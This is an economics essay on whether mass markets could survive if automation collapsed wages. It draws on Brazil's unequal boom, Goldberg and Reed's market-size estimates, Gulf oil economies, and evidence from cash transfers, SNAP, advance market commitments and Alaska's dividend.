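In a 1971 reply to Furtado, the economists Maria da Conceição Tavares and José Serra argued that better machines raise capital per worker but don't have to raise capital per dollar of output. They also thought Furtado had mistaken idle factories for inefficient ones. If a $300 factory can produce $100 of goods a year, it needs $3 of capital per dollar of output. If it can sell only $60 of goods, it appears to need $5. Brazil had completed a large investment program in 1960, and demand then grew too slowly to use all the new capacity.

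By the time their paper appeared, Brazil was booming. Its economy grew by about 11% a year from 1968 to 1973 while incomes became more unequal. Tavares and Serra attributed the growth to public investment and new consumer credit, which let better-off households buy cars and appliances. Spending by low-paid workers grew slowly, but other demand grew more than enough to offset this.

Suppose goods for workers make up 40% of output and grow by 2% a year, while investment and goods for better-off households make up the other 60% and grow by 15%. Total output then grows by almost 10%, even though the mass market hardly expands. Brazil's military government helped bring about this pattern by offering credit to richer households and building roads for their cars instead of public transportation. Bresser-Pereira (1973) described the country's boom as a new model of development, in which concentrating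 income in the middle and upper classes created enough demand for the luxury goods that industry supplied.

Critics questioned whether the boom depended on inequality. According to Serrano and colleagues, Wells pointed out in 1976 that low-income Brazilians had been buying cheaper durable goods since the 1950s, so rising inequality should have reduced sales of these goods. Saboia replied in 1983 that sales had grown while inequality was rising. This growth disproves the prediction that the market would shrink, but sales might have grown even faster if workers' pay had kept up. Tavares herself thought that an economy could grow under many distributions of income and that Brazil's government had chosen an unequal one.

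The economist Edmar Bacha coined the name "Belindia" for a divided country, with a small, rich Belgium inside a large, poor India. In such a country, average growth is a poor measure of how most people's incomes change. If the richest fifth receive 60% of income and gain 10% in a year, while everyone else gains 2.5%, national income rises by 7%.

In *On the economics of development*, Bacha (2018) recalls the fierce argument over why Brazil had become more unequal. Carlos Langoni blamed a shortage of skilled workers, while Bacha and his colleague Lance Taylor blamed the government for repressing unions and letting the minimum wage fall behind inflation. Bacha and Taylor found that incomes had grown least among people earning close to the minimum wage.

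Both explanations imply that Brazil's new car buyers included many people with good salaries. Bacha thought that managers' pay followed company profits, but managers still had to work for it. Murphy and colleagues admit that leaving skilled workers out of their model is an important omission, and they cite Taylor and Bacha on this point. The boom is therefore good evidence that an economy can grow quickly while low wages lag, but much weaker evidence about an economy in which managers and engineers lose their pay too.

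Brazil's rapid growth ended after 1980. Bacha attributes much of the collapse to a sharp rise in the price of investment goods relative to other prices, so the slump doesn't show that Furtado was right. Furtado had already changed his mind, writing to Tavares that he now saw "less a tendency towards stagnation than a perpetuation of underdevelopment". Tavares came to a similar view. Fernández (2024), in *Tributo a Maria da Conceição Tavares*, quotes her as saying that Latin America's biggest problem "is not stagnation, but income distribution".

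### How large a market poor countries need

Goldberg and Reed (2023), in *Demand-Side Constraints in Development*, estimated how many customers a country needs, which case histories can't show. They used data from 94 developing countries between 1981 and 2015, divided into 377 five-year periods, and looked for periods in which the share of people living on less than $1.90 a day fell continuously. They defined the middle class as people living on $11 to $110 a day. These amounts are in 2011 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries.

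They start from Murphy and colleagues' break-even condition and assume that mass production, once companies adopt it, raises wages and reduces poverty. Goldberg and Reed couldn't observe those companies' profits, so they borrowed a method that economists use to work out how large a town must be to support another shop. They estimated how large a country's market must be before poverty keeps falling. They measured a country's home market as

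home market = people outside the middle class + 503 million × middle-class share of the population

They then added the foreign markets that the country could reach through trade agreements. The total had to be equivalent to about 325 million people outside the middle class. By this formula, equality matters most in small countries. A country without trade would need a middle-class share of 25% if it had 200 million people outside the middle class, and 59% if it had 30 million.

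Trading partners can substitute for a middle class at home, and their incomes matter far more than their populations. Goldberg and Reed use Afghanistan as an example. Access to Pakistan's market, where income per person is three times Afghanistan's, would be equivalent to adding about 120 million people at home. Iran has fewer people than Pakistan but ten times Afghanistan's income per person, and access to its market would be equivalent to adding about 400 million.

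Exports also bring in money that people spend on local products and services. Exports grew by an average of 10% a year in the five years before a period of steady poverty reduction, compared with 6% before other periods. When Goldberg and Reed removed trade from their model, Ghana, Côte d'Ivoire and the Philippines no longer had large enough markets, while China and Indonesia still did.

They also simulated making each country as equal as Slovakia was in 1992, the most equal case in their data. The market grew in four of the five countries they highlighted but shrank in Côte d'Ivoire, where average income was so low that sharing it evenly would have left fewer people in the middle class. In Murphy and colleagues' model, too, equalizing incomes can shrink the market when average income is very low.

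The estimates are rough. Other reasonable measures of the same things give thresholds from 126 million to 545 million people. The main version classifies 61.5% of periods correctly, but poverty fell steadily in 57% of them, so always guessing that it would fall does nearly as well. A model that uses only geography and the origins of each country's legal system fits slightly better. The middle-class result is more robust than the population result because it also appears when Goldberg and Reed compare different periods in the same country.

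Goldberg and Reed's middle class begins at $11 a day, or a little under $6,000 a year at today's prices. An American who lives on $40,000 a year would have to lose about 85% of it to fall below that line, even if nothing became cheaper. Many Americans would therefore remain in this global middle class after a large fall in wages, but not if wages almost disappeared and no other income replaced them. The second half of Goldberg and Reed's argument would also fail in an automated economy, because new factories that needed no workers would not raise wages.

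*Income inequality and minimum consumption* finds that inequality slows the growth of consumption in poor countries but may make no difference in rich ones. In its model, the slowdown depends on how many people can't afford the basics, rather than on inequality itself. A country with high average income normally has few such people. If wages collapsed and nothing replaced them, it could have many, and consumption growth could slow despite the high average income.

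### When income comes from oil

Oil exporters resemble an automated economy more closely, because a small workforce can produce enormous income. Most of that income goes to the oil's owner, which in the Gulf states is the government.

Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates share much of their oil revenue with their citizens. Most Kuwaitis and Qataris with jobs work for the government, and citizens receive free health care, cheap electricity and help with housing. Alaska pays its residents a cash dividend from oil, but the Gulf states distribute much of the money as salaries. National accounts record these salaries as labor income, although oil revenue funds them and the government might manage with far fewer employees. If governments responded to automation in the same way, labor's share of income could remain fairly high even after most work had been automated.

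Foreigners make up almost nine-tenths of the population in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Some are well-paid professionals, but many clean, drive or build for low wages, live in shared housing and send money home. Malls sell imported luxury brands and large cars to citizens and professionals, while discount shops in the same city sell cheap clothes, food and phones to laborers.

The Gulf economies could not function without foreign laborers but would lose much less if many of the citizens in government offices stopped working, yet the citizens receive far more. A person's share of the oil money depends mainly on citizenship, so people whose work has little economic value can still be good customers if the state gives them a share.

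The Gulf states import most of their consumer goods. Their factories use cheap energy to make aluminum, fertilizer and plastics, mostly for export. Small populations and high costs may explain the reliance on imported consumer goods just as well as inequality does. People there can buy mass-market goods that aren't produced locally because factories elsewhere already make them for billions of other people.

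Sharing oil income is also easier in a small country. A government that receives $50 billion a year from oil could give 400,000 citizens $125,000 each. Divided among 230 million people, roughly the population of Nigeria, the same money comes to $217 each.

Goldberg and Reed note that Nigeria has had periods of fast growth without lasting poverty reduction. They suggest, but don't separately test, that oil income never reached enough people to create broad demand. Venezuela had more oil income per person but was still about as unequal as its poorer neighbors, according to *Income Distribution and the Quality of Life in Latin America*, so having enough money to share evidently didn't ensure that a government would share it widely.

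### How an automated economy would differ

The rich in nearly all these economies depended on other people's work. Planters fed and clothed the people they enslaved, Brazilian companies paid their managers well, and Gulf employers pay enough to attract migrants. Owners of machines that could do everything would have no such reason to provide for anyone else. After a near-total collapse in wages, poor people could therefore buy less than the historical cases suggest. This difference matters less if wages fall by only half, since employers would still need many workers.

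Better technology pushes in the opposite direction. A Colombian mill in the 1850s needed many customers to pay for its machines, and its cloth could not cost less than the cotton and labor used to make it. Automated factories could design products for much smaller markets and sell them for little more than the cost of materials and energy. Poor people could therefore afford many more kinds of goods than Colombian farm workers could on a similarly small share of national income. The historical comparison is probably too pessimistic, but only for goods that need little land or other scarce resources.

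A rich country would also inherit working mass-production factories, finished designs and millions of used cars and appliances, whereas Colombia had to attract enough customers before it could build its first factories. This inheritance would soften the decline for some years, but the advantage would fade as equipment wore out and companies decided whether enough customers remained to justify replacing it.

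High average income also makes sharing easier. Côte d'Ivoire had too little income for equality to create a middle class, but the United States produces about $90,000 per person a year. At today's prices, giving every American enough to reach the bottom of Goldberg and Reed's middle class would take 6% to 7% of that output. Automation might raise output and reduce that share. The United States would not face Nigeria's problem of too little oil money per person, but it might face Venezuela's problem.

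East Asian exporters industrialized by selling to countries whose workers had money to spend, and Gulf citizens buy goods that companies developed for those same workers. A worldwide collapse in wages would largely remove those customers, making mass production harder to sustain than it was in the countries that exported their way out of poverty. Luxury imports would not drain money from the world's producers as they did from Colombia's, because every import is another country's export. But if machines made the luxuries, the money would go to the machines' owners, and artisans anywhere would gain little.

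## Product markets when transfers or dividends replace wages

Even if wages collapsed worldwide, governments could give people another income to spend. A shopkeeper earns the same from a $20 sale whether the money comes from a wage, a benefit or a dividend. The products companies make would still depend on who receives the money, how steady it is and whether recipients can choose what to buy.

### Four ways to replace wages

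The simplest design is a basic income, which pays every person the same amount in cash. It gives firms customers, but in Falk and Tsoukalas's model it gives them no reason to automate less. If most people had no other income, nearly all of them could pay about the same price for a given product. Companies could then sell to almost everyone or only to capital owners, with few buyers in between. Middle-income buyers have often bought new products before most people could afford them, so without these buyers some products might take longer to become cheap.

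Payments to displaced workers can instead reflect what each person used to earn, so former accountants and former cleaners would keep buying different things. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model an economy where AI lowers the pay of some workers, such as routine coders, and raises the pay of others, such as the engineers who build it. The government taxes the second group to compensate the first. If it only restores displaced workers' old level of consumption, the tax rate rises at first and later falls, because the engineers' pay outgrows the fixed sum needed. The rate keeps rising if the government preserves displaced workers' share of output.

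For someone who earned $50,000 before output doubled, the first target guarantees $50,000 and the second $100,000. Under the first, companies would keep their mass market, but it would stop growing. American supermarket data suggest that the introduction of new products depends on how fast demand grows rather than how large it is. This design suits a situation in which some people's pay falls sharply. If nearly all pay disappeared, few well-paid workers would be left to tax, and young people who had never worked would have no lost wage to replace.

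A third design is a public fund that owns shares and pays everyone a dividend. The dividend would rise or fall with capital income, so a long stock market slump might cut sales at supermarkets as well as jewelers. Finally, governments can provide goods themselves or buy them from companies. That guarantees a market for particular products, but officials choose much of what recipients get.

### How large a payment would restore the mass market

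In the earlier example with output held at 100, mass-market sales dropped from 80.4 to 54.8 when workers' income fell from 60 to 5. Suppose the government now taxes owners 20 and divides the money equally among everyone. Workers, who make up 90% of the population, receive 18 and spend 17.8 of it on mass-market goods. Owners lose 18 on net, so they spend 9.4 less on mass-market goods and 4.1 less on exclusive goods, and invest 4.5 less. Mass-market sales therefore rise by only 8.4.

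The gain is about twice as large if owners already have all the ordinary goods they want, because the tax then takes money they would have spent on other things.

| Payment, as a share of national income | Workers' share of income | Mass-market sales | Sales if owners are satiated at 21 | Sales if owners are satiated and output doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 54.8 | 26.0 | 30.9 |
| 10% | 14% | 59.0 | 34.9 | 48.7 |
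| 20% | 23% | 63.2 | 43.8 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 32% | 67.4 | 52.7 | 84.4 |
| 40% | 41% | 71.6 | 61.6 | 102.2 |

Without growth, restoring the old mass market would take a payment of 61% of national income, which is more than most governments collect in tax. If output doubled, 28% would be enough, even if owners were satiated. In the United States today, a payment of 20% of national income would give each adult and child about $18,000 a year.

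The payment would matter more if owners' savings lay idle. In the version of Imas's model where output falls to 52, moving the same 18% of income to workers raises output to about 63.

### What sellers did with new money in Kenya

Between 2014 and 2017, the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in rural Kenya. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) reports the results. The researchers randomly chose which of 653 villages would receive the money and varied how many received it in each area, so they could measure the effect on neighbors. In the peak year, the payments equaled about 16% of annual output in the villages that received them.

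Eighteen months after the payments began, recipients were spending 13% more than they otherwise would have, and so were households that had received nothing. Local businesses' sales rose by 65% in villages that received money and by 48% in those that didn't. The margin of error for the 65% estimate runs from about 10% to 120%. Prices rose by only 0.1% on average, and each dollar of aid raised local output by about $2.50.

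Businesses could sell more without raising prices because they had been partly idle. The average business outside farming served 1.9 customers an hour, so a miller who had been waiting for customers could grind more grain. Owners bought little new equipment, and the number of businesses didn't grow. The experiment is good evidence that sellers will serve poor people who receive money, but little evidence about whether sellers would develop new products for them. A permanent income would give companies more reason to invest than a single payment does.

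A national program would probably have a much smaller effect per dollar. The Kenyan money came from donors outside the area, whereas taxing owners would reduce some of their spending. Much of the extra income in Kenya reached neighbors as wages, which they spent locally. Egger and colleagues estimate that recipients spent 76 cents of each dollar on local production. If everyone who then earned that money spent the same share, a dollar would create $3.20 of output, somewhat more than the researchers measured. If machine owners received most of it and only 23.5 cents of each dollar was spent again, as in Imas's automated economy, the total would be about $1, because firms' sales to recipients would lead to little further spending.

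### Food benefits and American grocery stores

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps) gives about 40 million low-income Americans a card they can use only for food. As benefits grew during and after the Great Recession, the number of stores accepting the cards rose by 67% between 2007 and 2012. Byrne, Dong and colleagues (2024) found in *Welfare Implications of Increased Retailer Participation in SNAP* that many of the stores that joined were dollar stores, drugstores and warehouse clubs. Most stores had to stock perishable food to qualify, which could mean buying refrigerators, and higher benefits made that fixed cost worth paying.

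The stores that joined added products, and their sales rose by 5%, while nearby competitors lost 1% to 2%. Recipients' nearest participating store was 16% closer on average. The number of participating stores stayed high after benefits shrank, as one would expect, since the stores had already paid for the refrigerators. Byrne and colleagues found no evidence that prices changed, though they looked only at the six months before and after a store joined.

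Economists disagree on how larger benefits affect prices over several years. *What is the Impact of Food Stamps on Prices and Products Variety?* (Jaravel 2017) used differences in how easy states made it to enroll in food stamps. In states where enrollment among eligible people rose by ten percentage points more, prices of foods with strong local brands rose 0.2 percentage points a year more slowly for eligible households, relative to other households. Product variety also grew faster for eligible households and stores' margins fell, suggesting that higher demand attracted more competition.

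Leung and Seo (2022), in *How Do Government Transfer Payments Affect Retail Prices and Welfare?*, found the opposite effect on prices. They used data from more than 20,000 stores and differences in how states update the benefit formula's allowance for utility bills. In October 2008, the allowance raised benefits more in New Hampshire than in Wyoming, although temperature trends in the two states had been almost the same. A 1% increase in benefits per resident raised grocery prices by 0.08%, and by more where a few chains dominated. An extra dollar of benefits was worth about 70 cents to recipients in cheaper or additional groceries and 50 cents to sellers, while other shoppers lost 40 cents through higher prices.

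Both price results could be right, because Jaravel compared poorer households with richer ones in the same state and would have missed a price rise that affected both groups. But his finding of lower margins is hard to reconcile with sellers using market power to raise prices. Leung and Seo have the stronger evidence on overall prices, since their data cover far more purchases and the quirk in the formula was largely unrelated to local demand. They also found no significant change in the number of stores opening or closing, which is evidence against the idea that higher benefits attract new competitors.

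Either way, recipients keep most of the benefit. If Leung and Seo's estimate held for a doubling of benefits, grocery prices would rise by about 6%, and the benefits would still buy 89% more food. Cash might raise prices less than a food card because recipients spread it over many goods. That would fit the tiny price increase in Kenya and the modest rise in markups that Mongey and Waugh estimate for general payments.

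### When the state delivers the goods

A food card increases demand at local shops, whereas a box of food reduces it. In *The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers*, Cunha, De Giorgi and Jayachandran (2019) compared cash with food aid in about 200 Mexican villages. The government randomly assigned each village to receive monthly boxes of rice, oil, canned fish and other packaged food, cash of similar value, or nothing.

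The boxes lowered the local price of the foods they contained by about 4%, while the cash had no detectable effect on prices. But in the poorer and more remote villages, where shops had few rivals, cash raised food prices by 1.5%. The lower prices that came with boxes in those villages gave consumers an extra benefit worth 14% of the aid, at the expense of local shopkeepers and farmers.

These results suggest that cash works well when several companies compete for recipients' money. If one company controlled an essential good, the government could help poor people more by supplying that good directly than by giving them cash, because the company would then have to compete with the state. Direct supply would also shrink the market for private sellers. A government that supplied all basic groceries might feed people better but remove much of the incentive to develop better groceries.

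### Markets that exist because a government buys

Government subsidies can also lead companies to develop products that recipients could not afford by themselves. Medicare Part D, which subsidizes drugs mostly for people who no longer live on wages, led companies to run more clinical trials. Blume-Kohout and Sood found in *Market Size and Innovation* (2013) that research grew most for the types of drug that Medicare patients used most.

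In an *advance market commitment*, funders promise to subsidize purchases of a product that is not yet available. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of childhood pneumonia, in poor countries. Manufacturers that agreed to charge no more than $3.50 a dose received another $3.50 a dose on an initial portion of their sales. Kremer, Levin and Snyder, who helped design the program, reported in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020) that more than 150 million children had received the vaccine. Poor countries also caught up with the worldwide vaccination rate about five years faster than they did for the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment.

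Companies had already developed pneumococcal vaccines for rich countries, so the commitment mainly persuaded them to build enough factories. The commitment is weaker evidence that a promise to buy can lead companies to invent something new. To do that, the promise would have to cover years of research that might fail, and companies would have to trust future governments to honor it.

Funding a product directly can cost a government much less than giving people enough cash to make it viable. The mathematics course in the earlier example would cost $5 million to write but bring in only $1.4 million. A government could cover the $3.6 million gap. To close it with cash alone, the government would have to raise what each household would pay from $7 to $25, which would require more than tripling household incomes. Cash is better for ordinary goods that companies already know how to sell, because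 officials have no special knowledge of which shoes or phones people want.

### A wealth fund, a tax or a basic income

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent decades. Airlines and car dealers there advertise sales when the money arrives. Lorenz Kueng found in *Excess Sensitivity of High-Income Consumers* (2018) that residents spent about 25 cents of each dividend dollar on nondurable goods and services within three months. High-income households spent more than 50 cents, although in most models owners spend less of an extra dollar than workers do. The dividend added little to those households' income, so their spending is weak evidence of how people with no other income would behave, since they would have to spend nearly all of it.

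Imas favors a national fund of this kind, with stakes that people cannot sell. Otherwise some people would sell their stakes in an emergency, or lose them in a scam, and be left with neither wages nor capital. He argues that a fund would support demand without discouraging investment, as taxes on profits might.

That advantage depends on where the fund gets its shares. Alaska financed its fund with royalties on oil from state land. A government without such a windfall would have to buy shares with tax revenue or borrowed money, or require companies to give it some. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal to require large companies to give part of their stock to a public fund. Investors who expected this would value those companies less, just as they would if they expected a tax.

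Once the fund exists, it does much the same for consumers as a tax. A government that owns 30% of a company has a claim to the same share of its profit as one that taxes profits at 30%. The tax brings in money every year, whereas a shareholder receives only what the company pays out or what other investors will pay for the shares. But the value of the shares rises automatically with capital, while a basic income keeps pace only if a rule raises it. If a basic income started at 10% of output and stayed fixed while output grew by 10% a year, it would be worth 1.5% of output after twenty years.

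Growiec and colleagues expect a fund, or a basic income financed by capital taxes, to reduce inequality most once AI can do all essential work. Taxes on AI services would bring in less and less, because income would shift to the owners of chips and robots. Land cannot leave the country, but natural resources earn less than 5% of income today, far too little to fund a payment of 20%. Owners might move other capital abroad, so one proposal bases companies' contributions on their domestic sales.

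The share of the country's capital that the fund needs also depends on how far wages have fallen. In the example, capital income was 40 before the collapse, so a fund paying out 20 would need half of the capital. After the collapse, capital income is 95, so about a fifth would be enough. A government could wait and take a smaller stake, but by then the owners would have much more money to spend opposing it.

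### Whether the payments would last

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that people without economic value could not count on transfers or dividends. Governments and companies invest in schools, health and infrastructure partly because they depend on the income workers produce. If AI produced that income instead, governments, like those that live on oil revenue, would have less reason to keep the public healthy, educated or satisfied. People could still ask for a share of the income, but they could no longer press for it by striking or withholding taxes on their pay.

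Jan Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) without assuming that anyone intends harm. They argue that markets and states have served people partly because they needed workers, consumers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI fills those roles, companies and governments that rely less on people may gain an advantage over their rivals. Economic influence also brings political influence, so losing one would speed up the loss of the other. Growiec and colleagues add the more ordinary danger that owners would lobby to make a basic income grow more slowly than output.

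Alaska shows how a popular payment can shrink even when its recipients have jobs and votes. After oil prices fell, the governor cut the 2016 dividend roughly in half, and the state's supreme court ruled that residents had no automatic right to the full amount. Legislators have since set the dividend each year, often well below what the old formula would provide.

Retired people are the best example of a group that has kept its income while doing little paid work. They vote in large numbers, and governments have protected their pensions for decades. Their case is only partly reassuring, because the workers who pay for pensions expect to receive them one day, while owners of capital would have no such expectation about a basic income. Gulf citizens also keep their share of oil income whatever their work is worth, though their governments exclude foreign laborers from it. Norway was a stable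 democracy before it found oil and has kept its oil wealth in public hands, which suggests setting up a public fund while most people still have economic power.

Companies that sell to ordinary households would also want the payments to continue. Fortune (2025) described a Pennsylvania grocer who got 25% of his store's revenue from SNAP. But a company has less reason to support the payments when it has to pay for them because, as with Henry Ford's raise, nearly all the benefit goes to other sellers.

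Growth could leave owners with little to gain from abolishing the payments. The $18,000 payment is a fifth of US output per person today but would be only 2% if that output grew tenfold. However, recipients would then be a very small part of the market, and companies might neglect them as much as governments did. The whole objection is strongest if wages collapse almost completely. If wages only halved, the millions of people still working could defend the payments.

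Even temporary doubt about whether a payment will arrive can shrink the market it supports. During the US government shutdown in late 2025, SNAP households cut their weekly grocery spending from $233 to $210 before the benefits due on November 1 failed to arrive, according to the research firm Numerator. Sales then fell at Grocery Outlet, a discount chain where benefit cards had accounted for about 9% of sales the year before, Grocery Dive reported.

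Lasting cuts to SNAP followed in 2026. FoodNavigator's *Grocery volume declines deepen as SNAP cuts reshape shopper behavior* (2026) reported that Americans bought 0.4% to 2.2% fewer groceries in each month from February to June than a year earlier. Purchases had started falling before the cuts, so other causes contributed. A grocer can respond to such a drop by ordering less food, but a company needs to expect the payments to continue for years before it spends $50 million on a new product for people who live on transfers.
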